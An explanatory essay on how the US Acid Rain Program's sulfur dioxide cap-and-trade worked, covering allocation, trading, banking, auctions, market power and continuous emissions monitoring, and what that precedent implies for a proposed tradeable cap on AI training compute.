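# The US Acid Rain Program as a Precedent for Tradeable Limits on AI Training Compute

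## How the sulfur dioxide market worked and what a compute quota would be

The Acid Rain Program is a US federal program, run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that limits how much sulfur dioxide power plants may emit. The gas comes mainly from burning coal. Congress created the program in Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It was the world's first large cap-and-trade system, meaning a rule that sets a total limit and lets those covered buy and sell shares of it. Emissions fell early and costs were well below forecasts, so people who want to limit a measurable quantity without dictating each firm's methods often cite it. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose a similar limit on the computation used to build advanced AI models. Whether the precedent applies depends largely on how the sulfur market worked.

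### Coal, acid rain and uniform rules

Sulfur dioxide reacts in the air to form sulfuric acid, which falls as rain, snow or dry particles. By the late 1980s, people were increasingly concerned that this acid was damaging lakes, forests and buildings in the northeastern United States and southeastern Canada. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012) reports that the United States emitted about 25.9 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1980, about 17.5 million of them from power plants. Most coal plants stood east of the Mississippi, many were old, and the wind blew from west to east. The Midwest would therefore pay for most of any cleanup, and the Northeast would get most of the benefits people then expected.

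Earlier regulation had made acid rain worse. Air quality standards of the 1970s limited the concentration of pollutants near the ground, and utilities responded by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, many over 500 feet high. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that the stacks cleared the local air by releasing the gas high enough to come down as acid tens or hundreds of miles away.

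Before 1990, most air pollution law was what economists call command-and-control, in which the regulator sets an emission rate or a technology for each source and allows no trading. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a new coal plant could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU (a unit of heat) of fuel, and a utility could meet that rate by buying low-sulfur coal. After Congress amended the act in 1977, regulators required new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise have released. Only a scrubber, a device that strips the gas from the exhaust, could do that, so even plants that burned low-sulfur coal needed one. These standards applied to newly built plants and did not cover the old eastern plants that emitted the most.

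### A cap in two phases

George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to cut acid rain by half, and his administration sent Congress a bill the next summer. The aim was to bring annual sulfur dioxide emissions ten million tons below their 1980 level. White House staff looked for the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point past which each further ton becomes sharply more expensive to remove, rather than deriving the target from the damage acid rain did. Schmalensee and Stavins note that no credible estimates of the benefits at other target levels existed. Staff thought the elbow lay at a cut of seven or eight million tons, and that trading would push it higher by an amount they could not estimate. Bush's advisers offered him cuts of six, eight and ten million tons, and he chose ten. According to former officials and researchers whom Chan and colleagues convened at Harvard in 2011,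 it helped that ten had two digits and was half of emissions.

Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units in the country. They were spread across 110 power plants and 61 utility companies, according to Stavins (2005) in *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*. Congress listed the units in the statute by state, plant and generator, and gave each an annual sulfur dioxide allowance. In Ohio, the allowances ranged from 760 tons for one generator at the Miami Fort plant to 80,560 tons for one at the Gavin plant.

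The regulator set each unit's tonnage by multiplying its average annual fuel use from 1985 to 1987 by a standard emission rate, which was 2.5 pounds per million BTU in Phase I and 1.2 pounds in Phase II. A unit that had burned 30 trillion BTU a year would get 37,500 tons a year in Phase I and 18,000 in Phase II. Because the formula used past fuel use, a utility could not raise its share by burning more coal after the law passed.

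Phase II began in 2000 and extended the limit to about 3,200 units, covering nearly every coal-fired plant in the continental United States. The national cap was 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. The statute, reprinted in EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015), sets the cap at 8.90 million tons, subject to listed exceptions. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* mentions 50,000 bonus allowances a year for plants in ten midwestern states, which would account for the difference. Existing units that served generators of 25 megawatts or less were exempt.

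### Allowances, trading, banking and the auction

Each allowance permitted a plant owner to emit one ton of sulfur dioxide and was used up when the owner surrendered it to EPA. Every year, EPA gave almost all allowances to existing plants for free. At year's end, it compared each unit's measured emissions with the allowances in the unit's account. An owner who had too few allowances paid a penalty of $2,000 for each excess ton and lost the same number of allowances from a later allocation.

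If the unit with 18,000 allowances would emit 25,000 tons with no changes, its owner could buy 7,000 more allowances or cut emissions by 7,000 tons, or do some of each. The owner could cut emissions by installing a scrubber, switching to cleaner coal or running the unit less. If emissions fell to 15,000 tons, the owner could sell or keep the 3,000 leftover allowances. Under the statute, a retired unit kept receiving its allowances. If closing a unit had forfeited them, owners would have had a reason to keep old boilers running.

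A sale took effect once both parties had certified it and EPA had recorded it. EPA did not have to approve trades beforehand. Stavins thinks this mattered, since requiring prior approval had hampered an EPA trading program in the 1970s. Buyers did not have to own a power plant. By March 1998 unrelated parties had traded 20.3 million allowances.

Owners could save unused allowances for later years, which is called banking, but could not use an allowance before its year. A 1996 allowance, for example, was still valid in 2003. Many utilities cut more than they had to in Phase I and saved the surplus, so emissions fell well below the Phase I limit. Emissions then exceeded the annual cap in the early years of Phase II as owners used the allowances they had saved, and power plants did not get down to 8.95 million tons until 2007. This was within the rules because a cap with banking limits total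 emissions over the years, so emissions in a single year can exceed the annual cap.

A unit that started up after 2000 generally got no free allowances and had to buy them from companies that might be its competitors. Congress therefore had EPA withhold 2.8 percent of each year's allowances and auction them, with the proceeds going back to the plants that had given them up. Federal regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, set the amount at 150,000 allowances a year through 1999 and 250,000 a year from 2000. Anyone may bid, including environmental groups, and EPA cannot set a minimum price. In the March 2026 auction, the 250,000 allowances are split evenly between those usable immediately and those usable from 2033 (EPA 2026).

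The auction mattered less for the allowances it supplied than for the information it gave about prices. Incumbents did not hoard allowances to shut out newcomers, though some people had feared they would. EPA held its first auction in 1993, two years before any plant had to comply, and the bids came in below what the industry had predicted. Several companies cancelled orders for scrubbers. Congress had also provided a fallback, a direct sale at a fixed $1,500 a ton, which the government dropped in 1997 because nobody needed it.

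Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, an allowance still "does not constitute a property right", and nothing in the law limits the government's power to end or restrict it. But Congress did not give EPA the authority to tighten the cap, and this omission later helped to end the market.

### Why the allowances were free

In theory EPA could have auctioned every allowance and used the money to cut taxes. But utilities already expected to spend billions of dollars a year on cutting emissions in half, and according to Chan and colleagues, Congress and the White House judged that charging them for the other half would double the cost of the bill. The expected losers were midwestern power companies that burned high-sulfur coal, and Chan and colleagues call compensating them with free allowances critical to winning their support, or at least their acquiescence.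 Schmalensee and Stavins add that state regulators in 1990 set electricity prices according to utilities' costs, so lawmakers assumed that the value of free allowances would go to customers rather than shareholders. Consumer groups, economists and environmental organizations made little argument for an auction.

Free allocation also gave members of Congress something to bargain over. Units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 allowances in each year of Phase I. Plants that installed scrubbers got a bonus, which senators from high-sulfur coal states had sought because scrubbers let plants keep burning that coal. Fast-growing utilities and states with clean plants also benefited. In Phase II, most of this bargaining could not raise the total number of allowances, because the law required EPA to shrink everyone's basic allocation in proportion if the total exceeded the cap.

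The votes usually quoted for the bill are the Senate's 89–11 on April 3, 1990, and the House's 401–21 on May 23, when each chamber passed its own version. The chronology in EPA (1990) shows that the two chambers then negotiated a common text, which the House passed 401–25 and the Senate 89–10 in October, and Bush signed it on November 15. In the earlier votes, 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber were in favor, along with 91 percent of Senate Democrats and 96 percent of House Democrats.

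These margins reflect more than members' views on emissions trading. The bill had seven titles, which also covered smog, car exhaust, toxic chemicals and the ozone layer, and a member could vote for it while caring about only one of these. The Senate leadership had also changed. George Mitchell of Maine, a state that acid rain hit hard, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as majority leader, and Mitchell and Bush each needed the other to get a bill. Free allowances did not win everybody over. Eleven senators voted no in April, and all five Democrats among them came from West Virginia, Illinois and Ohio. Still, a bill that charged those states' utilities for every ton seems unlikely to have done better.

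### Training compute, and three different limits on it

Today's widely used AI models are very large collections of numbers. Developers train a model by running data such as text through it and adjusting the numbers a little at a time to improve its output. They count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to build a model. It is an amount, like tons of sulfur dioxide, rather than a speed. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second (a million billion) for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and twenty thousand such chips perform the same number in 50 days.

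Proposals to "limit compute" can mean quite different things. One is a compute threshold, which is how laws that count training compute have worked so far. Suppose a law imposes a duty or a ban on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company could train ten models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, using 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total, without crossing the threshold, and a hundred other companies could do the same.

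A compute quota limits how much computation one developer may use in a period. With a quota of 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, a developer could train three models at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or one model three times that size, and would then have to stop. The quota is tradeable if a developer can sell what it does not use. But if the regulator gives every new company the same quota, total use still grows with the number of companies.

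A cap fixes the total for all developers together. If the cap is 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year and the regulator divides it into ten quotas, an eleventh company has to buy its share from the other ten. Only this arrangement matches the sulfur program, where each unit's allocation corresponds to a quota and the 8.95 million tons to the cap. The old rule of 1.2 pounds per million BTU was closer to a threshold, because each new plant could comply and still add to total emissions.

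A tradeable cap on compute puts no useful limit on the size of the largest model. If ten companies hold quotas and nine sell theirs to the tenth, that company can train one model with the entire year's cap, and with banking it could add what it had saved in earlier years. The sulfur program faced a similar problem, since a plant could buy enough allowances to foul the air around it. Congress dealt with this by leaving local air quality standards in force no matter how many allowances a plant held. A compute law meant to limit the largest model would need something similar alongside the cap, presumably a ban on training runs above a set threshold.

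Regulators would also have to decide who gets the quotas at the start. Copying the 1990 formula would mean giving them away in proportion to past use. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the largest scale of the time, would therefore get the most, and newcomers would have to buy from them.

### Six conditions

Economists who studied the sulfur program attribute its success to a fairly consistent set of conditions. Their list deserves some caution because nearly all of these conditions held at once in a single program, so nobody can say with confidence which were necessary. Some of the economists were also close to the program. Schmalensee, for example, sat on Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and EPA's statement on the day the bill was signed lists him among the key participants in the White House group behind it. Six conditions recur in these accounts, and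 each can be put as a question about training compute.

1. Are the sources few, and does the regulator know them? Congress could print the Phase I units in a table. Stavins sets the few hundred plants that mattered for acid rain against the far more numerous and varied sources of carbon dioxide.

2. Can the regulator measure the capped quantity precisely? Power plants had to run instruments in the smokestack throughout operation. One participant at the Harvard workshop had opposed this requirement because of its cost and later came to see it as central to the program's legitimacy.

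3. Is there an automatic penalty well above the price of a permit? Congress wrote the $2,000 into the statute, and allowances sold for $200 or less through 2003.

4. Does the harm follow the capped unit? A ton of sulfur dioxide is a ton whoever emits it, but where it lands matters somewhat, so trading could in principle have moved pollution to places where it did more damage. For compute the matching question is how closely danger tracks the number of FLOP.

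5. Are there cheap ways to cut, and do they differ from one source to the next? Utilities could install scrubbers, switch coal, blend coals or run a plant less, and the cost of each varied with a boiler's age and its distance from low-sulfur mines. If every plant had faced the same cost, there would have been little to trade.

6. Does one jurisdiction cover the activity, under settled law? Every regulated plant stood in the 48 contiguous states and answered to one federal agency. Stavins warned in 2005 that an international program for carbon dioxide would push emissions into countries that stayed out. The sulfur market itself had settled law for about a decade, until a court ruling and the rules that followed it took most of the demand for allowances away.

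## Economic theory: when tradeable permits meet a cap at least cost

Economists worked out the case for a market in pollution permits about twenty years before Congress created one. In the 1960s, American regulators controlled pollution mainly with standards, while economists recommended taxing each unit of pollution at the value of the damage it did. *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta 2020), a history of the period, explains that the tax was hard to put into practice because nobody could measure the damage with any confidence. *Pollution, Property and Prices* (Dales 1968) proposed an early form of cap-and-trade, in which the government would set total pollution without having to value the damage. Dales thought the total was a political decision, and wrote that economists "cannot be of any significant help" in making it.

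Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, then proved rigorously the conditions under which such a market meets the cap at the lowest possible cost. His proof takes the cap as given. Under those conditions, the market would also meet a cap that is far too loose or far too strict at the lowest cost, so the theory doesn't show how much sulfur dioxide, or how much computation, to allow.

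### Two plants and one cap

Suppose two power plants each emit 20,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, and the regulator wants to halve their combined emissions to 20,000 tons. Plant A can cut emissions for $100 a ton and Plant B for $500 a ton. If the regulator makes each plant cut 10,000 tons, A spends $1 million and B spends $5 million, for a total of $6 million. If A cuts all 20,000 tons and B cuts none, emissions fall by the same amount for $2 million.

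The regulator could order A to do all the cutting, but it would need to know both plants' costs, and A would object to paying for all of it. If the regulator issues tradeable allowances instead, it doesn't need to know either cost. If it gives each plant 10,000 allowances, A can free up an allowance by cutting one more ton for $100, and B will pay up to $500 for that allowance, so both gain from a sale at any price between $100 and $500. At $300, A cuts 20,000 tons for $2 million and sells its 10,000 allowances for $3 million, which leaves it $1 million ahead. B pays $3 million instead of $5 million.

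At real plants, the first tons are usually cheap to cut and later ones more expensive, so the cheapest way to divide the cuts depends on marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more ton. Suppose A's marginal cost rises by one cent with every ton it cuts and B's by three cents. If each cuts 10,000 tons, A's last ton costs $100, B's last ton costs $300, and the total is $2 million. Moving one ton of cutting from B to A would save about $200. Further moves save money until A cuts 15,000 tons and B cuts 5,000, when the last ton costs $150 at both plants and the total is $1.5 million. Beyond that point, moving another ton costs more than it saves. Total cost is therefore lowest when the plants' marginal abatement costs are equal.

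A market can bring the plants to this point without anybody calculating it. Let P be the price of an allowance, *a* the number of allowances a plant received, *e* the tons it emits, and C(*e*) what it spends to keep its emissions down to *e*. Its total bill is then

C(*e*) + P × (*e* − *a*)

In *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (Hahn 1981), a plant that emits one more ton avoids its marginal abatement cost but must buy another allowance at price P or give up the chance to sell one. The plant therefore cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals P. Because every plant faces the same P, they all have the same marginal abatement cost. The price moves until plants want exactly as many allowances as exist, which keeps total emissions at the cap.

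### Why the starting allocation drops out

The number of allowances a plant received enters its bill only through P × *a*, and this amount stays the same however much the plant emits. A plant with a generous allocation is richer, but it faces the same choice about the next ton. In the example with constant costs and a price of $300, the regulator can divide the 20,000 allowances in any way and A still does all the cutting:

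| Allowances given to A and B | A cuts (tons) | B cuts (tons) | A's net bill | B's net bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 | −$1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| 20,000 and 0 | 20,000 | 0 | −$4 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| 0 and 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property, meaning that the market reaches the same least-cost outcome whoever receives the allowances at the start. Schmalensee and Stavins note that this let Congress distribute sulfur allowances for political support without fear of raising the program's cost or weakening its effect on emissions. The distribution still matters to the owners, since B's bill ranges from nothing to $6 million depending on who receives the allowances.

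Permits also give firms a reason to keep looking for cheaper ways to cut emissions. Hahn points out that a firm gains nothing by cutting emissions below a fixed standard, and a regulator trying to write a clever standard often lacks information about industrial processes that companies keep secret. Under a cap, a firm that finds a cheaper method can sell the allowances it no longer needs. A tax on emissions would have a similar effect, but the regulator could not predict how much pollution would remain at a given tax rate.

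### What "least cost" means for compute

The same arithmetic applies to training compute. Suppose two developers would each use 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and a regulator caps their combined total at 2 × 10^26 and gives each a quota of 10^26. Each then has to give up 10^26 FLOP. Developer A loses $20 million for every 10^25 FLOP it gives up, and Developer B loses $100 million. Without trade, they lose $200 million and $1 billion. If A sells B its whole quota, A gives up all 2 × 10^26 FLOP and trains nothing that year, B gives up nothing, and the combined loss falls from $1.2 billion to $400 million.

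A power plant that installs a scrubber spends money and goes on selling electricity, while a developer that gives up compute mostly loses the profit it expected from the model it would have trained. The developer may also find a way to train the same model with less computation, in which case the abatement cost is the cost of finding it. But this kind of cut may do nothing for safety, because an equally capable model trained with fewer FLOP is presumably about as dangerous, whereas emitting less sulfur dioxide does reduce harm.

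For compute, then, "least cost" means that developers lose as little as possible of the value they place on computation. Tietenberg (2003) describes permits as flowing to their highest-valued use, which in a market means the highest bidder's use. B might bid more than A because its model would be more useful, because it has more cash, or because it expects to take A's customers. Customers who move from A to B are a gain to B and a loss to A, and no one can tell this transfer from a gain to everyone by looking at permit prices. A university lab with no revenue would bid low however valuable its research was.

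Google uses an internal market of this kind to divide several hundred thousand AI chips among teams that want to train models, as Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quota Marketplace*. Administrators give each team credits according to its importance to the business, software bids on the team's behalf, and about once a minute the system sets a price at which demand matches the available chips. Previously, planners assigned chips every quarter or half-year, and a team with an urgent job had to negotiate for more. Sivan and colleagues argue that rationing chip-hours without prices goes wrong once teams value their jobs differently, even if each job can have only one of two values.

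This is decent evidence that a market can price training compute and reallocate it at large scale, but weaker evidence about a market between companies. Google's teams share an employer, which can create extra credits to favor one of them. Rival developers would pay with their own money, and a regulator who created extra quota to favor one would raise the cap.

The least-cost result also applies only to what the permits count. Montgomery distinguished emissions from the pollution that people breathe. Hahn explains that if a ton from one plant does more harm than a ton from another, a single price per ton will meet a target for tons at least cost but will usually not be the cheapest way to clean the air. Krupnick and Oates add that, in that case, Montgomery's simpler system, with licenses for emissions, reaches the least-cost outcome only from a very restrictive starting allocation, which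 sometimes does not exist. Similarly, if 10^25 FLOP used for a model that can help design viruses is more dangerous than 10^25 FLOP used for weather forecasting, a single price for both would meet a compute target at least cost, but there would be cheaper ways to reduce the danger by the same amount.

### When a firm complies

The textbook result assumes, as Malik (2001) points out, that firms comply voluntarily. Suppose instead that they care only about money. A firm that emits one ton without an allowance saves the price of an allowance, P. If the regulator catches violations with probability π and fines the firm F for each ton, the firm expects to pay π × F. It therefore complies when

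π × F > P, or equivalently F > P ÷ π

At an allowance price of $200, a regulator who catches every violation needs a fine just above $200 a ton to deter violations. One who catches a tenth of them needs a fine above $2,000, which is also the amount Congress wrote into the sulfur law. If the quota price for the two AI developers is $60 million per 10^25 FLOP, halfway between their two values, the fine has to exceed $60 million per 10^25 FLOP when detection is certain and $600 million when the chance of detection is 0.1. At the lower chance, the fine for secretly training a model with 10^26 FLOP beyond the developer's quota would have to exceed $6 billion.

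The sulfur law also takes the missing allowances out of a later year's allocation. If the price stays the same, getting caught then costs F + P per ton, and the condition becomes π × (F + P) > P. If detection is certain, even a small fine is enough, because cheating only postpones the need for the allowance. If the chance of detection is 0.1, the fine has to exceed nine times the price, or $1,800 in the example.

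The condition does not depend on a firm's own abatement cost. In a working market every firm can buy an allowance for P, so every firm saves P by cheating on one more ton, and the regulator doesn't have to guess which firms are most tempted.

A company can't pay more than it owns, though, so a start-up with $500 million in assets has little reason to fear a $6 billion fine more than a $600 million one. A fine fixed in dollars also stops deterring violations if the permit price climbs high enough. Since nobody knows what a compute quota would sell for, setting the fine as a multiple of the market price would be safer.

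### The cost of making a trade

Finding a partner, agreeing on a price and doing the paperwork all cost money. Stavins analyzed how these transaction costs affect permit markets in a 1995 article. Two firms will trade only if the gap between their marginal abatement costs is larger than the cost of arranging the trade. In the first example the gap was $400 a ton, so the plants would trade if arranging the trade cost $50 a ton. At $450 a ton they would not, and total abatement cost would stay at $6 million. Some transaction costs also break the independence property, because firms that start far from the least-cost outcome stop trading before they reach it.

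Trading tends to be sparse in permit markets with few participants. In the early 1980s, paper mills and municipal wastewater plants on the Fox River in Wisconsin could trade rights to discharge waste. The expected savings were large, yet the survey *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) reports only one documented trade.

The fees should matter little to AI developers. Legal costs of $5 million would be less than 1 percent of a $600 million quota purchase. Secrecy could be a bigger problem. A developer that tries to buy quota reveals to its rivals that it is planning a large training run, so it may decide to use only the quota it has. An anonymous exchange would help somewhat, but with five participants, the others could probably guess who was buying.

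### One firm that can move the price

So far each firm has taken the permit price as given. Hahn worked out what happens when one firm is large enough to change it, and Montero's survey starts from his model. A large seller sells too few permits because each extra sale lowers the price it gets for all the others, and a large buyer buys too few because each extra purchase raises the price it pays for all of them. Hahn showed that the large firm's marginal abatement cost equals the permit price only if the firm starts with exactly as many permits as it will use. Any other allocation raises the total cost above the minimum, and the cost increases as the allocation moves further from that number in either direction.

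To see the size of the effect, suppose one large developer and a crowd of small ones share a cap of 10^27 FLOP, or 100 units of 10^25. For the large developer, the first unit is worth $200 million and each further unit is worth $2 million less. The same is true of the small developers taken together. The least-cost outcome is an even split, which costs them $5 billion in lost value compared with having no cap. Solving Hahn's model for different starting allocations gives:

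| Units given to the large developer | Units it uses after trading | Price per unit | Total cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | $67 million | $5.56 billion |
| 50 | 50 | $100 million | $5.00 billion |
| 75 | 58 | $117 million | $5.14 billion |
| 100 | 67 | $133 million | $5.56 billion |

The independence property fails here because the outcome depends on who received the quota, but the loss in this example is modest. The cap would cost $10 billion if the large developer received all 100 units and could not sell any. Compared with that, trade still captures about 89 percent of the possible gain even when the developer restricts its sales as a monopolist. A regulator could avoid the remaining loss by giving the large developer exactly 50 units, but it would need to know the developers' costs, which a permit market is supposed to make unnecessary.

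The AI frontier may not have Hahn's many small firms, since a handful of developers would all be large enough to affect the price. Montero finds the theory much less settled when there are several large firms. In one kind of model, they trade alongside a few small firms, and they nearly stop trading when the small firms become negligible. In his example, cutting pollution then costs twice as much as it would if the large firms bargained with each other, which he treats as a defect of the model. In another model, by Malueg and Yates, each firm submits a schedule of how much it would trade at each price. Firms trade too little, but the shortfall shrinks as their number grows. Montero objects that this result depends on restricting the schedules firms can submit, and that there would probably be many possible outcomes otherwise, including the perfectly competitive one. Economists therefore can't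 say how far a market of five developers would fall short of least cost, although both models predict too little trade.

The sulfur market had large firms too. Four of them received 43 percent of the allowances for 1995 to 1999, but the two studies of this market that Montero reviews found no sign that they manipulated the price. Banking may be part of the reason. A large buyer can hold the price down only by buying slowly, but holders of saved allowances can see that it will need more later, so they wait for a better price. Montero and Liski simulated a market in which a large firm and its small competitors differ only in who holds the saved allowances at the start. When the large firm held none, the opening price was about 4 percent below the competitive level and total costs were 7 percent above it. When it held all of them, the opening price was 55 percent above the competitive level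 and total costs were 28 percent above it.

The four sulfur firms were heavy buyers from 2000 on, which is the weaker position. Two large buyers, American Electric Power and Southern Company, had also sold about 1.1 million and 1.5 million allowances by the end of 2000, whereas a firm trying to keep the price down would do the opposite. Montero cautions that neither study compared allowance prices directly with marginal abatement costs, the proper test.

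For safety reasons, a compute regulator might want to stop developers from banking permits, so that none could save up enough for one enormous training run. But a ban would restore some of large buyers' power over the price.

### Buying permits to shut out rivals

In Hahn's model, the large firm manipulates the permit price only to lower its own costs, pushing it down when buying and up when selling. A firm that also competes with the other permit holders for customers may want permits to be expensive even when it is a buyer, because this raises its rivals' costs and lets it charge more for its own product. Montero credits Misiolek and Elder, in 1989, with first noticing this. A firm with market power in both the permit and product markets will therefore buy more permits, or sell fewer, than in Hahn's model. Depending on the starting allocation, this can reduce or increase the inefficiency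 Hahn found.

Suppose that for each 10^25 FLOP Developer A sells, Developer B trains a better model and takes $90 million of profit from A. Each unit sold then costs A $110 million, which is the $20 million the compute was worth to it plus the $90 million in lost profit. B will pay at most $100 million, so there is no sale. The two companies' combined profits are higher without the sale, but customers lose access to the model B would have trained. Neither company has broken a rule, and A need not even use the quota it keeps.

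Buying up permits to exclude competitors was less of a danger for sulfur. Because state regulators tied prices to costs, a utility had little to gain from making another utility's power more expensive. AI developers, by contrast, sell to the same customers around the world at prices they choose. Exclusion is most attractive when there are two or three developers. With five, a developer that buys up quota to stop a newcomer pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the other four, so each would rather another developer did it.

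A regulator would also struggle to detect exclusion by looking at trading records. In Montero's numerical example, a large firm with power in the product market drove up both the product price and the permit price while the number of permits traded stayed the same. Exclusion also weakens deterrence. The condition for compliance used the permit price because a firm could always buy a permit instead of cheating. If nobody will sell to Developer B, it gains the full $100 million from each unit it uses illegally, so at a detection chance of 0.1 the fine has to exceed $1 billion per 10^25 FLOP, up from $600 million.

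### Auctions with few bidders

Selling the permits instead of giving them away would not necessarily fix these problems. Montero shows that in an ordinary auction where everyone pays the same price, a large firm can do better by bidding nothing. The small firms then get all the permits at a low price, and the large firm buys some from them afterward for less than it would have paid if everyone had bid truthfully.

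Montero proposes refunding part of the payment so that each firm's net payment equals what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders. A firm's bid then affects how many permits it gets but not the price schedule it faces, so it does best to bid what permits are worth to it. The auction works with very few participants. Montero simulated it for three pulp and paper mills and two wastewater plants on the Bío-Bío River in Chile. Requiring the same waste concentration from all five would cost $11.7 million a year. Under the auction, they would spend $3.8 million on cutting waste and $2.5 million on permits, and further refunds could reduce the permit payments to about a tenth of the cost of cutting waste.

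This removes the reason to manipulate the permit price, but a developer may still bid for quota to keep it from a competitor, because doing so is part of the quota's value to the developer. A limit on how much quota one company may hold would address this more directly. It would also restrict how much of the cap could go into a single training run.

### Easier to watch, harder to trade

Having fewer firms makes a permit market easier to monitor but less competitive. Suppose an agency has no instruments and can carry out 100 inspections a year. Each of the roughly 3,200 generating units in the sulfur program would have about a 1 in 32 chance of being inspected. Even if inspectors never missed a violation, the fine would have to exceed 32 times the allowance price to deter cheating, or $6,400 at a price of $200. The sulfur program avoided this problem by requiring instruments in the smokestacks.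 With only five AI developers, the agency could inspect each one twenty times a year, and could station somebody permanently at every company. Detection would be much closer to certain for the activity it knew about, so the fine could be smaller.

A regulator could get more traders by lowering the amount of compute at which a company needs a quota. Fifty companies would make a more competitive market than five, but a regulator with 100 inspections could inspect each company only twice instead of twenty times. If the danger comes mainly from the largest training runs, it seems better to have too few companies in the system than too many. Market power makes a cap more expensive to meet but doesn't raise total use above it, while undetected training can.

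## Compliance records: monitors, yearly accounts and penalties

Congress required plant owners to measure their own emissions during every hour of operation and send the readings to EPA, rather than relying on inspections. The sulfur program's compliance record consists of those readings, so its reliability depends on whether the instruments were accurate and what happened when one broke.

### Two instruments in a smokestack

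Regulators call this continuous emissions monitoring, and its rules are in Part 75 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), allowances keep a consistent value only if the agency knows each unit's emissions accurately. If one plant's monitor read 20 percent too low, each of that plant's allowances would cover 1.25 real tons. Total emissions could then exceed the cap even though every account balanced.

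No single instrument in the stack measures tons. One instrument samples the gas and measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide in parts per million. Another measures how fast the gas is moving up the stack, which, multiplied by the stack's cross-section, gives the volume of gas per hour. The plant's computer then calculates

pounds of SO2 per hour = 1.66 × 10^-7 × C × Q

where C is the concentration in parts per million and Q is the flow in cubic feet per hour, converted to a standard temperature and pressure. The constant is the weight in pounds of the sulfur dioxide in one cubic foot of gas at one part per million.

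Suppose a large coal unit's exhaust contains 1,000 parts per million and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour. The formula gives 9,960 pounds, or about 5 tons, an hour. If the unit runs for 8,000 hours, it emits about 40,000 tons in the year.

Part 75 also covers nitrogen oxides, carbon dioxide and smoke opacity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 75* (2014) gives owners of units that burn gas or oil a cheaper option for sulfur dioxide. They can skip the stack instruments and calculate emissions from the fuel, since nearly all its sulfur ends up in the exhaust.

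### Testing the instruments

J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's reprint of the rule, requires an owner to install the instruments where their readings directly represent the unit's total emissions. The owner then runs certification tests and submits the results within 45 days, and EPA has 120 days from receiving a complete application to approve or reject it.

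Testing continues for as long as the unit runs. Every day, the plant feeds the analyzer gases of known concentration. If a reading is off by more than 5 percent of the instrument's full range, the monitor's data don't count until it passes the daily test again. Every quarter, the plant repeats the check at three concentrations, and each reading must be within 5 percent of the true value.

The most demanding test compares the plant's monitor with a second set of instruments. Once or twice a year, a testing team measures the stack gas at the same time as the monitor, in at least nine runs. The team averages the differences between the two readings, adds a margin for how much the differences vary, and divides the sum by the average reference reading. The result, called relative accuracy, can't exceed 10 percent. A monitor with a relative accuracy of 7.5 percent or less generally needs the test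 only once a year, which gives the owner a reason to maintain it well.

Suppose the reference instruments average 1,000 parts per million, the plant's monitor averages 960, and the margin is 15. Relative accuracy is (40 + 15) ÷ 1,000, or 5.5 percent, so the monitor passes. But its average error of 40 is larger than the margin, so it probably reads consistently low. The owner therefore has to multiply all later readings by 1,000 ÷ 960, or about 1.04, until the next test. If a monitor reads high, the owner can't adjust its readings down and has to fix it or surrender extra allowances.

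The correction for low readings removes most of what an owner could gain from a monitor that under-reports emissions. It therefore matters more than the 10 percent tolerance, which may seem loose for a market in single tons.

### When a monitor breaks

An owner might still gain from having no reading at all. If missing hours counted as zero, the cheapest way to comply would be to switch off the monitor. Part 75 therefore requires owners to fill every gap with a substitute value, and the value gets less favorable as the gap lengthens and the monitor's record worsens. This is called data substitution. The steps for sulfur dioxide concentration are as follows:

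| Share of recent operating hours with valid data | Length of gap | Value the owner must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, if higher |
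| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Highest concentration the unit could produce |

Suppose the analyzer on the 40,000-ton unit fails for three days, and the 90th percentile of its recent readings is 1,150 parts per million. If the analyzer has a good record, the owner reports about 54 tons more than the unit would have emitted at its usual 1,000. At an allowance price of $700, this costs about $38,000. If valid data cover less than 80 percent of recent hours and the unit could reach 3,000 parts per million, the owner reports about 717 extra tons, which cost about $500,000.

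Plants with scrubbers need a further rule, because an owner could otherwise switch off the scrubber and the monitor together and report substitute values from the hours when both were working. These owners have to keep records of how the scrubber is running, and they can use the more favorable values only if they have evidence that it was working properly.

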